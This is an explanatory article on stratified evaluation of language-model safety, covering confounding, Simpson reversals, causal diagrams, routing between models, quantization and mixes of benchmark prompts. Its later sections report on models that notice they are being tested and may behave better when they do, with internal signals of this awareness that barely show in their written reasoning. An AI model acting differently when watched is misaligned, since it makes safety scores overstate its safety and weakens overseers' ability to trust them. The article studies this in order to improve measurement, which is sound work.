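# Stratified evaluation of AI model safety across deployment contexts

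## Safety rates, contexts and confounding factors

Stratified evaluation of AI safety means splitting the results of a safety test into groups of similar test cases, such as medical questions and legal questions, and checking whether a finding holds within each group. Most of the work concerns large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to answer written requests. The method comes from statistics and epidemiology, where researchers compare treatments within groups of similar patients because an overall comparison can mislead. A language model's overall safety score can mislead in the same way, because it depends on both the model and what the testers happened to ask it.

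### Rates and strata

A safety property is a tendency that testers can count in a model's responses, such as refusing to help with a crime or not flattering the user. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) describes the usual method. Testers send the model a set of possibly harmful requests, and a second language model (the judge, or grader) labels each response harmful or not harmful. The headline figure is the share of responses labeled harmful. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) likens a benchmark, a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule, to a measuring instrument whose reading people treat as a property of the model.

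A deployment context is the set of conditions in which people use a model: the subject, wording and language of their requests, the tools the model can call, and the software around it. A stratum is a group of test cases that share a value of one of these factors, for example all the medical questions. The stratum rate is the rate within that group, and the pooled rate is the rate over all test cases combined.

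Suppose testers send a model 80 requests that invite misinformation and 20 that invite it to violate someone's privacy. It answers safely in 76 of the 80 (95%) and in 5 of the 20 (25%), so the pooled safe rate is 81 out of 100. Now swap the proportions, 20 and 80, and let the model behave exactly as before. It answers safely in 19 cases plus 20 cases, and the pooled rate is 39%. The pooled rate is a weighted average:

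pooled rate = (share of cases in stratum 1 × rate in stratum 1) + (share in stratum 2 × rate in stratum 2) + …

The rates in this sum come from the model's behaviour, but the shares come from whoever assembled the test.

### Three questions behind one score

A buyer choosing between two models wants to know which is safer. To compare them, an evaluation should use the same requests, wording and grading for both.

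A developer who moves a model from a chat window into a banking app needs to know whether it will behave the same way in both. To compare contexts, testers have to use matching requests in each. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), for instance, kept the user's request fixed and varied only the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before it. *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation* (2026) carried harmful inputs over into another task, summarising, and into other subject areas, such as finance and sports, to see whether the safety results stayed consistent.

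A safety team or a regulator may want to establish the stronger claim that a property holds in every context that matters. An average can't establish this, because a model that is safe in nine contexts and dangerous in the tenth can still have a high average. The relevant figure is therefore the lowest stratum rate. In the example above, the model's lowest stratum rate is 25%, although its average is 81%.

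Whether something is a confounding factor depends on the question being asked. The buyer needs to hold subject matter constant, but someone comparing medical use with legal use is studying the effect of subject matter and needs to hold wording constant.

### What makes a factor a confounder

A confounder is a factor that influences the outcome and differs in its distribution between the things compared, without being an effect of them. Take two models, A and B, that both answer safely 95% of the time on misinformation and 25% of the time on privacy. Model A gets the set with 80 misinformation requests and 20 privacy requests; model B gets the set with 20 and 80. Their developers report 81% and 39%. The models are equally safe, and the mix of subjects accounts for the entire gap of 42 percentage points. (An uneven mix can even produce a Simpson reversal, in which the pooled comparison points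 the opposite way from the comparison in every stratum.)

Greenland, Robins and Pearl (1999), in *Confounding and Collapsibility in Causal Inference*, put this idea in counterfactual terms, that is, in terms of what would have happened otherwise. The ideal comparison for model A's score is the score that model B would have had on A's requests. The testers only have B's score on B's own requests. Confounding is present when those two scores for B differ. The observed gap then splits into two parts:

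observed gap = (A on A's set − B on A's set) + (B on A's set − B on B's set)

In the example this is (81 − 81) + (81 − 39), a true difference of zero plus a bias of 42.

Greenland and colleagues give two conditions that any confounder must meet. It must be able to affect the outcome within each treatment group (here, for a given model), and its distribution must differ between the groups. These conditions are not quite sufficient when a factor has more than two levels, although many textbooks treat them as a definition. For example, two equally safe models might both have safe rates of 90%, 60% and 30% on three subjects. If one model is tested on equal numbers of prompts from each subject and the other only on prompts from the 60% subject, both score 60%. The comparison is unbiased despite the different mixes, because the easy and hard subjects cancel out. A difference in the make-up of two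 prompt sets is therefore a sign that a comparison may be biased, but testers still have to check whether it is.

A confounder must not be an effect of the things being compared, so the length of a response, which the model itself produces, cannot be one. VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013), in *On the definition of a confounder*, accordingly restrict the term to factors already in place before the exposure, which in a model test is the choice of model. An older definition counted any prior factor associated with both exposure and outcome, but they explain that controlling for some such factors introduces bias. They tested six candidate definitions against two requirements: controlling for all confounders should remove the confounding, and controlling for each confounder should, in some setting, help to remove or reduce bias. Only one candidate met both. It defines a confounder as a member of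 some minimal set of factors that together suffice to remove the confounding, where minimal means that no factor can be dropped. A factor may therefore need no attention once testers hold another one fixed. For example, if every privacy request in a test is in French and every other request is in English, testers who hold the subject fixed also hold the language fixed.

### How confounding enters AI testing

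Confounding arises most simply when models are tested on different prompts. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that the common sets of harmful prompts hold only 100 to 500 items, and that researchers often cut them further, to 40, 50, 100 or 159. Some do this to reduce computing costs and others to keep the harder items, and many document the selection poorly or not at all. Two published rates from the same benchmark may therefore come from different mixes of prompts. Even a small difference in the mix can matter. If a model's rates on two subjects are 95% and 25%, moving a tenth of all test cases from one subject to the other changes the pooled rate by 7 percentage points.

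Comparing safety between contexts is difficult because a benchmark's subject areas tend to differ in more than subject. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) tests models that developers have told to play a character. Its medical prompts come from two older collections, SafetyBench and SORRY-Bench, while its financial and legal prompts come from SafetyBench and SALAD-Bench. If a model did worse on one group, the cause could be the subject or the style of the source. Greenland and colleagues note that designers of experiments also use the word "confounding" when a design does not separate two effects, which is also called aliasing. Later analysis cannot separate the effects of two factors that coincide completely.

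Format is a common confounding factor. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) examined whether openly available models can distinguish a test from ordinary use, and found that their apparent ability dropped substantially once the experimenters separated format, such as a multiple-choice layout, from context. A model's general ability can also confound safety results. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) found that ambiguous safety verdicts on small language models correlated with prompt difficulty and model capability, and that the strength of the correlation depended on how each benchmark was built.

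Using records of real traffic doesn't avoid these problems, because companies deliberately send different work to different models. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that when an automated classifier flags a biology request to Fable 5, the request goes instead to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, a narrow set of higher-risk requests to Opus 5 goes to a less capable model or gets no answer. OpenAI uses a router that picks between models based on the context of the conversation. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced in September 2025 that conversations with signs of acute distress would go to a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying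 later that month that OpenAI had begun testing this safety routing and that it works message by message.

In such records, the riskiest biology requests have moved from Fable 5's set to Opus 5's, so Opus 5 could look worse in a comparison for that reason alone. Doctors create the same pattern when they choose a treatment according to how ill the patient is, and medical statisticians call it confounding by indication. It helps if the records at least show which model answered. Inspect, the testing software of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tracks this, as the institute's *Fallbacks* describes. Without that information, testers would attribute one model's answers to another.

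### Twenty models in ten domains

This matters because safe rates differ across subjects. In *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, Contreras (2026) tested 20 commercial models in May and June 2025 against ten written safety policies, with 25 adversarial prompts per policy. Contreras dropped 24 prompts because of inconsistent scoring, which left 226 prompts and 4,520 responses. Contreras works for Aymara, which sells the evaluation tool used in the study, and the same proprietary AI wrote the prompts and scored the responses. A human rater who did not see the AI's labels agreed with 93% of them in a sample of 226.

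| Safety domain | Mean safe rate, 20 models | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 95.7% | 77.3% | 100% |
| Malicious use | 91.8% | 68.0% | 100% |
| Hate speech and bias | 91.1% | 68.2% | 100% |
| Illegal activities | 84.6% | 52.0% | 100% |
| Self-harm | 79.5% | 50.0% | 100% |
| Copyright violation | 76.6% | 27.3% | 100% |
| Child and animal abuse | 75.0% | 43.5% | 95.7% |
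| Sexually explicit content | 60.0% | 8.7% | 100% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 53.8% | 20.0% | 90.0% |
| Privacy and impersonation | 24.3% | 9.1% | 45.5% |

The domain means span 71 percentage points, while the model averages span 34, from 86.2% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 to 52.4% for Cohere's Command R. Command R still reached 90.9% on misinformation, and Claude Haiku 3.5 scored only 45.5% on privacy and impersonation. That was the best score in the privacy and impersonation domain, so none of the 20 models was safe in all ten domains.

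Contreras found no pair of models that differed reliably after correcting for the number of comparisons, and attributes this to having only ten scores per model. The choice of test probably also mattered, because it treated the large differences between domains as noise. The published figures imply that domain accounts for about 64% of the variance among the 200 scores (20 models times 10 domains), and model for about 15%. With domain differences treated as noise, two models must differ by roughly 40 points for the difference to be reliable, and no two did. A stratified analysis would remove the domain differences first, reducing the required difference to roughly 21 points, and the top models differ from the bottom ones by more than that.

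Every model received the same prompts, so the mix of domains cannot bias the comparison between models. The comparison between domains is weaker because Contreras gave the prompt generator hand-written examples for three of them (hate speech, copyright and sexually explicit content). For sexually explicit content, the generator also received longer instructions that called for sharper prompts. These differences may account for some of the low score in that domain. They cannot explain the gap between misinformation and privacy, since both used the standard procedure. Part of that gap might come from a strict rule in the privacy policy, which counts impersonating a public figure as a violation. Contreras concedes that developers may see such impersonation as creative or satirical. The scores are for models from mid-2025 and will have changed since.

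### What random assignment secures

Suppose a company tosses a coin to decide whether each incoming request goes to model A or model B. Nothing about the request can then affect which model receives it. Msaouel, Lee and Thall (2023), in *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials*, credit the statistician Ronald Fisher with the insight that random assignment cuts the link between the treatment (here, the model) and every prior factor, including factors that nobody recorded. Matching on a list of known factors cannot ensure this for factors missing from the list.

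Greenland and colleagues stress that the balance holds only on average. A small experiment can still be lopsided. If ten privacy requests are split between two models by tossing a fair coin, one model gets eight or more of them about one time in nine. Testers can prevent this by randomising separately within each subject. They can also give the same request to both models, an option that doctors lack.

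However, random assignment does not make the requests representative of a larger population. Msaouel and colleagues distinguish random assignment from random sampling, in which every possible selection from a population is equally likely. The patients in a trial are those who came to the clinic and met the entry criteria. The trial supports a fair comparison of treatments among them, but applying the result to other patients requires a further assumption. Benchmark prompts are also a convenience sample, and Beyer and colleagues warn that real prompts may not follow the benchmark's distribution.

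Two randomised tests can favour different models, even without confounding, if they mix subjects in different proportions. Suppose model A answers safely in 95% of misinformation cases and 25% of privacy cases, and model B in 90% and 45%. If nine in ten requests concern misinformation and the rest concern privacy, A should score 88% and B 85.5%. If the subjects are evenly split, A should score 60% and B 67.5%. The size and direction of A's advantage depend on the subject, which statisticians call an interaction. A scores higher overall only when misinformation makes up more than 80% of requests.

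Epidemiologists have terms for applying a result from one group to another. *Transporting*, an introduction from 2025, uses "generalizability" for applying a result from a sample to the population it came from, and "transportability" for applying it to a partly or wholly distinct population. The glossary in *Transportability Analyses in Comparative Effectiveness Research* gives the key condition for transportability, which is that researchers must have measured, and adjusted for, every factor that both alters the effect and differs between the two populations. In the example, subject is the only such factor. A tester can calculate the result for any mix of the two subjects from the four stratum rates, but not from the pooled 88% and 85.5% alone.

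## When pooling results reverses a comparison

An uneven mix of prompts can exaggerate the gap between two models, or even make the safer model look like the more dangerous one. The table counts the harmful answers that two invented models, A and B, give to ordinary chat prompts and to cyber prompts, which ask for help attacking computer systems.

| | Chat prompts | Cyber prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
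| Model A | 18 of 900 (2%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 38 of 1,000 (3.8%) |
| Model B | 1 of 100 (1%) | 135 of 900 (15%) | 136 of 1,000 (13.6%) |

Model B is safer than Model A on both chat and cyber prompts, yet its pooled rate of harmful answers is more than three times A's. This is because 90% of B's prompts were cyber prompts, while 90% of A's were chat prompts, and both models give harmful answers far more often on cyber prompts.

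### The definition

A Simpson reversal occurs when a comparison has one direction in every stratum and the opposite direction when the strata are pooled. It is named after the statistician Edward Simpson, for his 1951 paper *The Interpretation of Interaction in Contingency Tables*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* credits Karl Pearson (1899) and Yule (1903) with noting the phenomenon earlier. Simpson's own example was milder than a reversal, since a treatment was associated with better survival among men and among women, but the association vanished when he combined them.

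Colin Blyth introduced the term "Simpson's paradox" in 1972, in *On Simpson's Paradox and the Sure-Thing Principle*, and stated it as a set of inequalities. The paradox occurs when an outcome is less likely overall under one option than under another, but at least as likely under the first option both when some condition holds and when it does not. In the table, the outcome is a harmful answer, the first option is model A, and the condition is that the prompt is a chat prompt.

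"At least as likely" allows ties, which a strict reversal does not. *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (2025) gives separate names to two related effects. In Yule's association paradox, pooling produces a difference that is absent within the strata, as with the two equally safe models that scored 81% and 39% on different mixes of misinformation and privacy requests. In the amalgamation paradox, the pooled association is stronger, or weaker, than the association in each stratum.

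The same paper's formal definition requires the comparison to go the opposite way from the pooled result in every subgroup where both sides have data. Some of the best-known examples do not meet this definition. In 1973 the six largest graduate departments at the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 45% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants. Women had the higher admission rate in four of the six departments and men in the other two, so the reversal was not complete. The pooled figures were still badly misleading, because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants.

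Pooling reversed the result of a comparison between two treatments for kidney stones. Treatment A had a higher success rate than treatment B for both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). Overall, however, A succeeded in 78% of cases and B in 83%, because doctors had given A mostly to patients with large stones, which are harder to treat.

### How uneven the mix has to be

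With the shares of prompts as weights, the two pooled rates are:

A: (0.9 × 2%) + (0.1 × 20%) = 1.8% + 2.0% = 3.8%

B: (0.1 × 1%) + (0.9 × 15%) = 0.1% + 13.5% = 13.6%

The split in the table is extreme, but a reversal doesn't need anything so lopsided. Suppose that a fraction x of A's prompts and a fraction y of B's prompts are cyber prompts. A's pooled rate is then 2 + 18x percent and B's is 1 + 14y percent. B looks worse whenever

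y > (1 + 18x) / 14.

With x at 10%, as in the table, B looks worse once cyber prompts exceed 20% of its set. Test sets with 10% and 25% cyber prompts would look similar to most readers of a safety report, but the difference would be enough to rank these two models in the wrong order.

A small imbalance is enough to cause a reversal here because subject affects the harmful rate much more than the choice of model does. Moving from chat to cyber prompts raises the rate by 18 percentage points for A and 14 for B, while switching models changes it by 1 point on chat prompts and 5 on cyber prompts. When the stratifying factor has a weaker effect than the choice of model, a reversal takes a larger imbalance or can't happen at all. It can't happen if the worse model's lowest stratum rate is above the better model's highest, because a model's pooled rate always lies between its lowest and highest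 stratum rates.

Pooling can produce a reversal of almost any size. Suppose model A gives harmful answers to 1% of chat prompts and 100% of cyber prompts, and model B to 0% and 99%. If nearly all of A's prompts are chat prompts and nearly all of B's are cyber prompts, A's pooled rate is close to 1% and B's is close to 99%, even though A's rate is higher in both contexts.

### Why equal weights rule it out

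No reversal can occur when both models have the same share of prompts in each stratum. Write a₁, a₂ and so on for A's stratum rates, b₁, b₂ and so on for B's, and w₁, w₂ and so on for the shares, which are now the same for both. Subtracting one weighted sum from the other gives

pooled A − pooled B = w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + …

If A has the higher rate in every stratum, every bracket is positive. The shares are never negative and add up to 1, so the pooled difference is a weighted average of the stratum differences in the brackets. It must therefore be positive and lie between the smallest and the largest of them. For the two invented models, any shared mix of prompts would put A's harmful rate between 1 and 5 points above B's.

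This holds for differences between rates but not for odds ratios, which many statistical programs report. The odds are the number of harmful answers divided by the number of safe ones, and an odds ratio is one model's odds divided by the other's. Suppose half of each model's prompts are easy and half are hard. Model A gives harmful answers to 50% of the easy prompts and 90% of the hard ones, while model B does so for 10% and 50%. The odds ratio is 9 in both strata, but the pooled rates are 70% and 30%, which give an odds ratio of about 5.4. The direction can't change, but the pooled odds ratio is smaller than the ratio in either stratum even though the mixes are identical. This is an amalgamation paradox without confounding.

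The proof also accounts for the feeling that a reversal ought to be impossible. Blyth's paper concerns the sure-thing principle of the statistician Leonard Savage, which holds that if someone would prefer one option knowing that an event had happened, and would also prefer it knowing that the event had not happened, they should prefer it without knowing. By that reasoning, a buyer who would choose B for a chat prompt and B for a cyber prompt should choose B for an unknown prompt. Blyth used an example to argue that the principle does not apply to options that involve a sequence of operations. With the two models, the buyer's reasoning works if the choice of model leaves the mix of prompts alone, because both models then have the same weights. The pooled rates in the table break that condition. (Whether to go by the pooled or the split figures in a given case depends on what the factor is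 and how it relates to the model.)

Testers get equal weights by giving every model the same prompts. This protects against reversal when results are split by subject, wording, language or any other factor that the prompt fixes, including factors that nobody thought to record. But testers sometimes drop responses that they can't score, and the weights become unequal if they drop more from one model than from another. Identical prompts also don't guarantee equal weights for strata based on the responses themselves. If one model writes long responses to most prompts and another to few, a split by response length could still show a reversal.

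### Claims of reversal in AI safety

As of October 2026, searches of preprints and the wider web found no published AI-safety results that meet the full definition. This is not very surprising, because most published comparisons give every model the same benchmark, which rules out a reversal when results are split by any feature of the prompts. Reversals are also fairly rare in general. If all possible two-by-two-by-two tables of proportions are equally likely, exactly one in sixty shows a reversal. They are most likely to turn up in records of real use, where companies route risky requests to particular models, but companies seldom publish those records split by model and type of request.

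Two papers from 2026 do invoke Simpson's paradox for their own results. Both report something worth knowing, but neither result is a reversal.

#### Training against gender bias

Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, asked whether training a model to be less biased about gender changes its other biases, an effect known as bias spillover. They used three small, openly available models from 2023 and 2024: Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. (The numbers give the approximate size in billions of parameters, the values that a model learns in training.)

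Their test was BBQ, a benchmark of 58,492 multiple-choice questions about nine attributes, such as age, religion and disability. Half of the questions are ambiguous. In one, two parents choose between a male and a female preschool teacher, and the model must say which teacher is good. The text doesn't include enough information to tell, so the correct answer is "not answerable". The other half add the missing information, for instance that the male teacher had more experience and the female teacher had bad reviews, so the correct answer is one of the people described.

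Paraschou and colleagues trained each model on 3,847 of the gender questions with direct preference optimization, a method that adjusts a model to favor the better of two answers. They then retested it on the other attributes and on held-out gender questions. With both kinds of question pooled, accuracy rose on every attribute in all three models. They report average gains of 14.5 percentage points for Mistral, 7.6 for Llama and 3.7 for Qwen, but those averages include the gender questions, even the ones used in training. Without the gender questions, the gains are 13.0, 5.9 and 3.6 points.

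Questions about physical appearance look different once split. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model | Ambiguous questions | Questions with enough information | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | −11.0 | +25.1 | +6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −14.3 | +20.3 | +3.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −2.4 | +8.8 | +3.2 |

After training, accuracy fell on one kind of question and rose on the other. Paraschou and colleagues describe this as in line with Simpson's paradox, but a reversal would require accuracy to fall on both kinds while the pooled figure rose. That was hardly possible here, because the models answered the same questions before and after training, and half of those questions were ambiguous. The pooled change is therefore the average of the two separate changes. For Llama, the average of −14.3 and +20.3 is +3.0.

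The training's effect differs between ambiguous and unambiguous questions, so the pooled gain depends on BBQ's even split between the two. If more than about 59% of the questions about physical appearance had been ambiguous, Llama's pooled accuracy would have fallen. For Qwen, the threshold is about 78%. Nobody knows what share of questions is ambiguous in ordinary use, so a developer can't tell from the pooled gain whether the training would make these models fairer in a product.

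Mistral's figures also need correcting for formatting. The models had to answer with a single letter. Mistral gave a valid answer to 1,471 of the 1,576 questions about physical appearance before training, and to 1,575 afterwards. The published accuracies match the counts only if they leave out invalid answers, so the accuracies before and after training cover slightly different sets of questions. Counting invalid answers as wrong would raise Mistral's pooled gain from 6.5 to 11.0 points, but part of that larger gain would come from better formatting, not fairer answers. Accuracy on ambiguous questions would still fall, but by about 7.6 points instead of 11.0.

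The evidence for harmful spillover beyond physical appearance is weak. Only Llama's accuracy on ambiguous questions fell significantly for disability (4.0 points) and sexual orientation (5.6 points), and all three models improved on ambiguous questions about race. Training may have caused the physical appearance result by making the models less cautious about naming a person. Before training, Mistral got 89% of the ambiguous questions right but only 47% of the others. Afterwards it got 78% and 72%, as would be expected from a model that picks "not answerable" less often. That wouldn't explain the improvement on race, though. The training and test questions also came from the same benchmark, so it is hard to separate what the models learned about bias from what they learned about the format.

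#### Compressing models

Quantization means storing a model's parameters with fewer bits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examines a shortcut that developers may be tempted to take after quantizing a model, which is to skip or postpone the safety tests if the quality of its writing and answers has held up.

Kadadekar assembled 51 rows of results, each for one model in one storage format. The six models had up to about 7 billion parameters. The formats were GGUF, at seven levels of precision, and two four-bit formats, AWQ and GPTQ. For each model, Kadadekar calculated correlations between quality and safety measures across formats. BERTScore, a quality measure that rates how close a text is in meaning to a reference text, correlated positively with refusal of harmful requests in three models and negatively in the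 other three. The sign of the correlation differed between models for all 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure.

Kadadekar calls this "a direct instance of Simpson's paradox". Pooling would reverse a correlation if, for example, all six models showed a positive correlation and the pooled data showed a negative one. When some models show a positive correlation and others a negative one, there is no common direction to reverse.

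The split in signs is also weak evidence that the models really differ. If quality and safety were unrelated, and each of the six models' correlations were independently as likely to be positive as negative, all six would share a sign only 1 time in 32. About 35 of the 36 pairings would therefore split by chance alone. Each correlation also rests on fewer than ten formats. Kadadekar acknowledges that the individual correlations have little statistical power and treats the result as a rough screen. The result is a reason not to rely on a single pooled correlation, but it can't show whether the models behave differently or whether quality and safety are unrelated in all of them.

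The paper's better evidence is a count that doesn't depend on correlations. Kadadekar looked for rows in which quality improved, or fell by no more than 2 percentage points, while refusal of harmful requests fell by at least 10 points. In the nine rows that qualified, refusal fell by 12 to 68 points.

| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
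| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GGUF (Q3_K_S) | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | GGUF (Q2_K) | +2.4 | −12.3 |

A tenth row, Mistral 7B in the lowest-precision GGUF format, narrowly missed the quality limit. Its quality fell by 2.1 points and its refusal by 11.4 points.

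Each row compares a compressed model with a less compressed version of itself on the same prompts, so a different mix of prompts can't explain the result. A few clear cases are enough here because the shortcut depends on steady quality guaranteeing steady safety. The labels also seem fairly reliable. Gemma 3 12B judged the responses, and Claude Sonnet 4 agreed on 89.9% of the 11,470 it relabeled, with none of the ten rows changing category. However, both judges are language models and may share blind spots. Kadadekar also didn't formally test whether quality was equivalent before and after compression, and the results may not carry over to larger models.

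The nine rows are also unevenly spread across formats. They make up 20% of the 45 compressed rows, but 7 of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ rows (64%) and only 2 of the 34 GGUF rows (6%). Lower precision alone doesn't explain the gap, because none of the six rows in GGUF's own four-bit format (Q4_K_M) is among the nine. But Kadadekar added the AWQ and GPTQ results to earlier GGUF ones, and ran the GGUF models with one program and the AWQ and GPTQ models with others. Some of the lost refusals might therefore come from the software rather than the format, for example from a difference in how it presents the user's request to the model.

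## Which factors should be held fixed

The same numbers in the table for the invented models A and B can support the opposite conclusion if the columns are labeled differently. Suppose testers give both models the same 1,000 prompts, let each model decide whether to use a tool such as a web browser, and then split the responses by whether the model used one.

| | No tool used | Tool used | All prompts |
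|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 18 of 900 (2%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 38 of 1,000 (3.8%) |
| Model B | 1 of 100 (1%) | 135 of 900 (15%) | 136 of 1,000 (13.6%) |

B still has the lower rate of harmful answers in both columns, but A is now the safer model to deploy. A company that deploys B can expect harmful answers to 13.6% of requests like these, compared with 3.8% for A, because B uses a tool nine times as often and both models give more harmful answers when they use one. The uneven split now comes from the models rather than from the testers, as it did when the columns were chat and cyber prompts, so a company that deploys B also gets its heavy tool use.

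*Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl, 2013) makes the same point with a drug. Of the patients who took it, 50% recovered, against 40% of those who didn't. But within each sex, the patients who took it did worse (60% against 70% for men, and 20% against 30% for women). A drug can't change a patient's sex, so the separate figures for men and women are the right ones. If the two groups were instead patients with high and low blood pressure after treatment, the pooled figures would be the right ones, because changing blood pressure may be how the drug works.

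Choosing which table to use requires knowledge of how the data came about. Pearl shows that the two causal explanations can produce exactly the same figures, so no statistical test can distinguish them, however much data is collected.

### The back-door criterion

Pearl's rule for making the choice uses causal diagrams, in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. A factor can be linked to the choice of model and to harmful answers in three main ways. (Each diagram also has an arrow straight from the model to the harmful answer, which the table leaves out.)

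| Role of the factor | Diagram | Split by it to compare the models? |
|---|---|---|
| Confounder | model ← subject → harmful answer | Yes |
| Mediator | model → tool use → harmful answer | No |
| Collider | model → mention of testing ← blatant request → harmful answer | No |

The first diagram fits a company whose router picks a model according to the subject of the request. Subject then affects both which model answers and how likely a harmful answer is. This creates a back-door path, which is a path from model to outcome that starts with an arrow pointing into the model. The path produces an association between model and outcome that the model itself doesn't cause. Comparing the models on requests about the same subject blocks the path.

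A mediator lies on a path from the model to the outcome, so it carries part of the model's effect. Splitting the results by a mediator removes that part, as happens when testers compare models A and B separately with and without tools.

A collider is a common effect of two other factors. A path through a collider is initially blocked, and splitting by the collider opens it. Suppose someone tosses two coins and reports that at least one landed tails. Anyone who then sees that the first coin is heads knows that the second is tails, although neither coin affected the other.

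For a single factor, the back-door criterion has two conditions:

1. The factor is not an effect, direct or indirect, of the choice of model.
2. Holding the factor fixed blocks every back-door path between the model and the outcome.

If a factor meets both conditions, the split figures give the model's effect. If every back-door path is already blocked, the pooled figures give it too. Testers can check the first condition by asking whether the factor would have had the same value if the other model had received the request. The request's subject and language would have been the same, but tool use might have differed.

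Giving every model the same prompts, or assigning prompts at random, removes all the arrows into the model in the causal diagram. This removes the back-door paths, so the pooled comparison is fair.

The criterion can't be shortened to "split by anything that came before the choice of model and nothing that came after". *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2020) shows that splitting by some earlier factors introduces bias, while splitting by some later ones does not. Suppose a company's free plan runs model A and its paid plan runs model B, and malicious users are equally common on both, so the pooled comparison is fair. The company flags free accounts at the first sign of trouble but paid accounts only after serious abuse. A flag then depends on both the plan and the user's intentions. Paid accounts are worse than free ones among the flagged accounts, and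 also among the unflagged ones. Splitting by flag would therefore make B look more dangerous in both strata, even though the flags came before the requests.

Splitting by some effects of the model makes the comparison less precise but doesn't bias it. For example, if one model opens more of its responses with a greeting, and greetings have no other connection with harm, then splitting by greeting only reduces precision.

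### Response length and refusals

Evaluators often split results by response length, whether the model refused, and whether its reasoning mentions being tested. These are post-treatment variables, meaning that the model itself influences them.

Response length can affect the outcome because a longer response has more room for harmful detail and may be harder to grade. Comparing only responses of similar length removes any effect that a model has on the outcome by writing more. It also means comparing models on different requests, since a request that gets a short answer from one model may get a long one from another.

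*Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) describes an experiment on reasoning quality in which models were told how long to reason about questions with unquantifiable uncertainty. Assigning longer reasoning made capable models do worse, but when the analysis used the number of steps the models actually wrote, more steps were associated with better performance. The paper gives more weight to the result for assigned lengths, because the number of steps depends on the model and the question as well as the instruction. Safety testers who want to measure the effect of reasoning length can likewise set a length limit for every model.

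Splitting by refusal can be even more misleading. Suppose models E and F both receive the same 1,000 dangerous requests. E refuses 900 and gives harmful answers to 50 of the other 100. F refuses none and gives harmful answers to 200. Among answered requests, E's harmful rate is 50% and F's is 20%. Among all requests, E's rate is 5% and F's is still 20%, so E gives harmful answers a quarter as often. E looks worse among answered requests because it refused most of the requests that could have gone wrong, and the 100 that remained were unusually difficult.

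E's developers could still learn from the 50% figure that the model does badly on the requests it answers, but the figure isn't a valid comparison of E with F.

### Mentions of being tested

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning sometimes includes a remark such as "this looks like a test". If models behave better when they notice a test, safety scores will overstate how safe they are in ordinary use. One remedy is to drop the transcripts with such remarks and calculate the score from the rest.

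But these remarks also depend on the model. Bharadwaj, summarizing work by the AI company Goodfire and UK AISI, reports that newer open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, make them more often. The wording of the request also has an effect. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, calling a task hypothetical raised the share of one model's reasoning that showed signs of awareness from 1.7% to 3.9%. A mention of testing is therefore likely to be a collider, a variable that both the model and the request affect.

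Suppose models C and D each receive 500 blatant requests for harmful help and 500 subtle ones. Each model refuses 90% of the blatant requests and 50% of the subtle ones. C mentions testing in its reasoning on 400 of the blatant requests and none of the subtle ones, while D never does. Suppose too that these mentions have no effect on C's behavior.

| | Refused, all responses | Refused, testing mentioned | Refused, testing not mentioned |
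|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 700 of 1,000 (70%) | 360 of 400 (90%) | 340 of 600 (57%) |
| Model D | 700 of 1,000 (70%) | – | 700 of 1,000 (70%) |

Keeping only the transcripts without mentions removes 400 blatant requests from C's set and none from D's. A tester who does this will wrongly conclude that C is 13 percentage points less safe than D. The tester could also wrongly conclude, from the 33-point gap within C's own results, that C behaves better when it notices a test.

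Splitting by blatancy as well would solve the problem in this example, because C refuses 90% of blatant requests with or without a mention. But in practice, testers may not know every factor that leads to both a mention and a refusal.

*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) analyzes 500 responses from Qwen3-32B to each of 55 harmful prompts that often led the model to mention testing. The model refused 79.8% of the time when its reasoning said that the user was testing its safety, compared with 34.7% when its reasoning didn't mention testing, a gap of 45 points. Giving each prompt equal weight reduces the gap to 35 points, which suggests that part of the original gap came from which prompts drew the mentions. The remaining 35 points could be an effect of the mention, or something earlier in the reasoning, such as noticing how dangerous the request is, could lead to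 both the mention and the refusal.

A model that doesn't mention being tested may still be aware of it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found signals inside six open-weight models that separated test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to test prompts showed no sign of awareness, and the internal signal barely correlated with what the models wrote. The signal might partly reflect the style of test prompts rather than awareness of a test. Either way, excluding transcripts that mention testing is a poor way to find out how an unaware model behaves.

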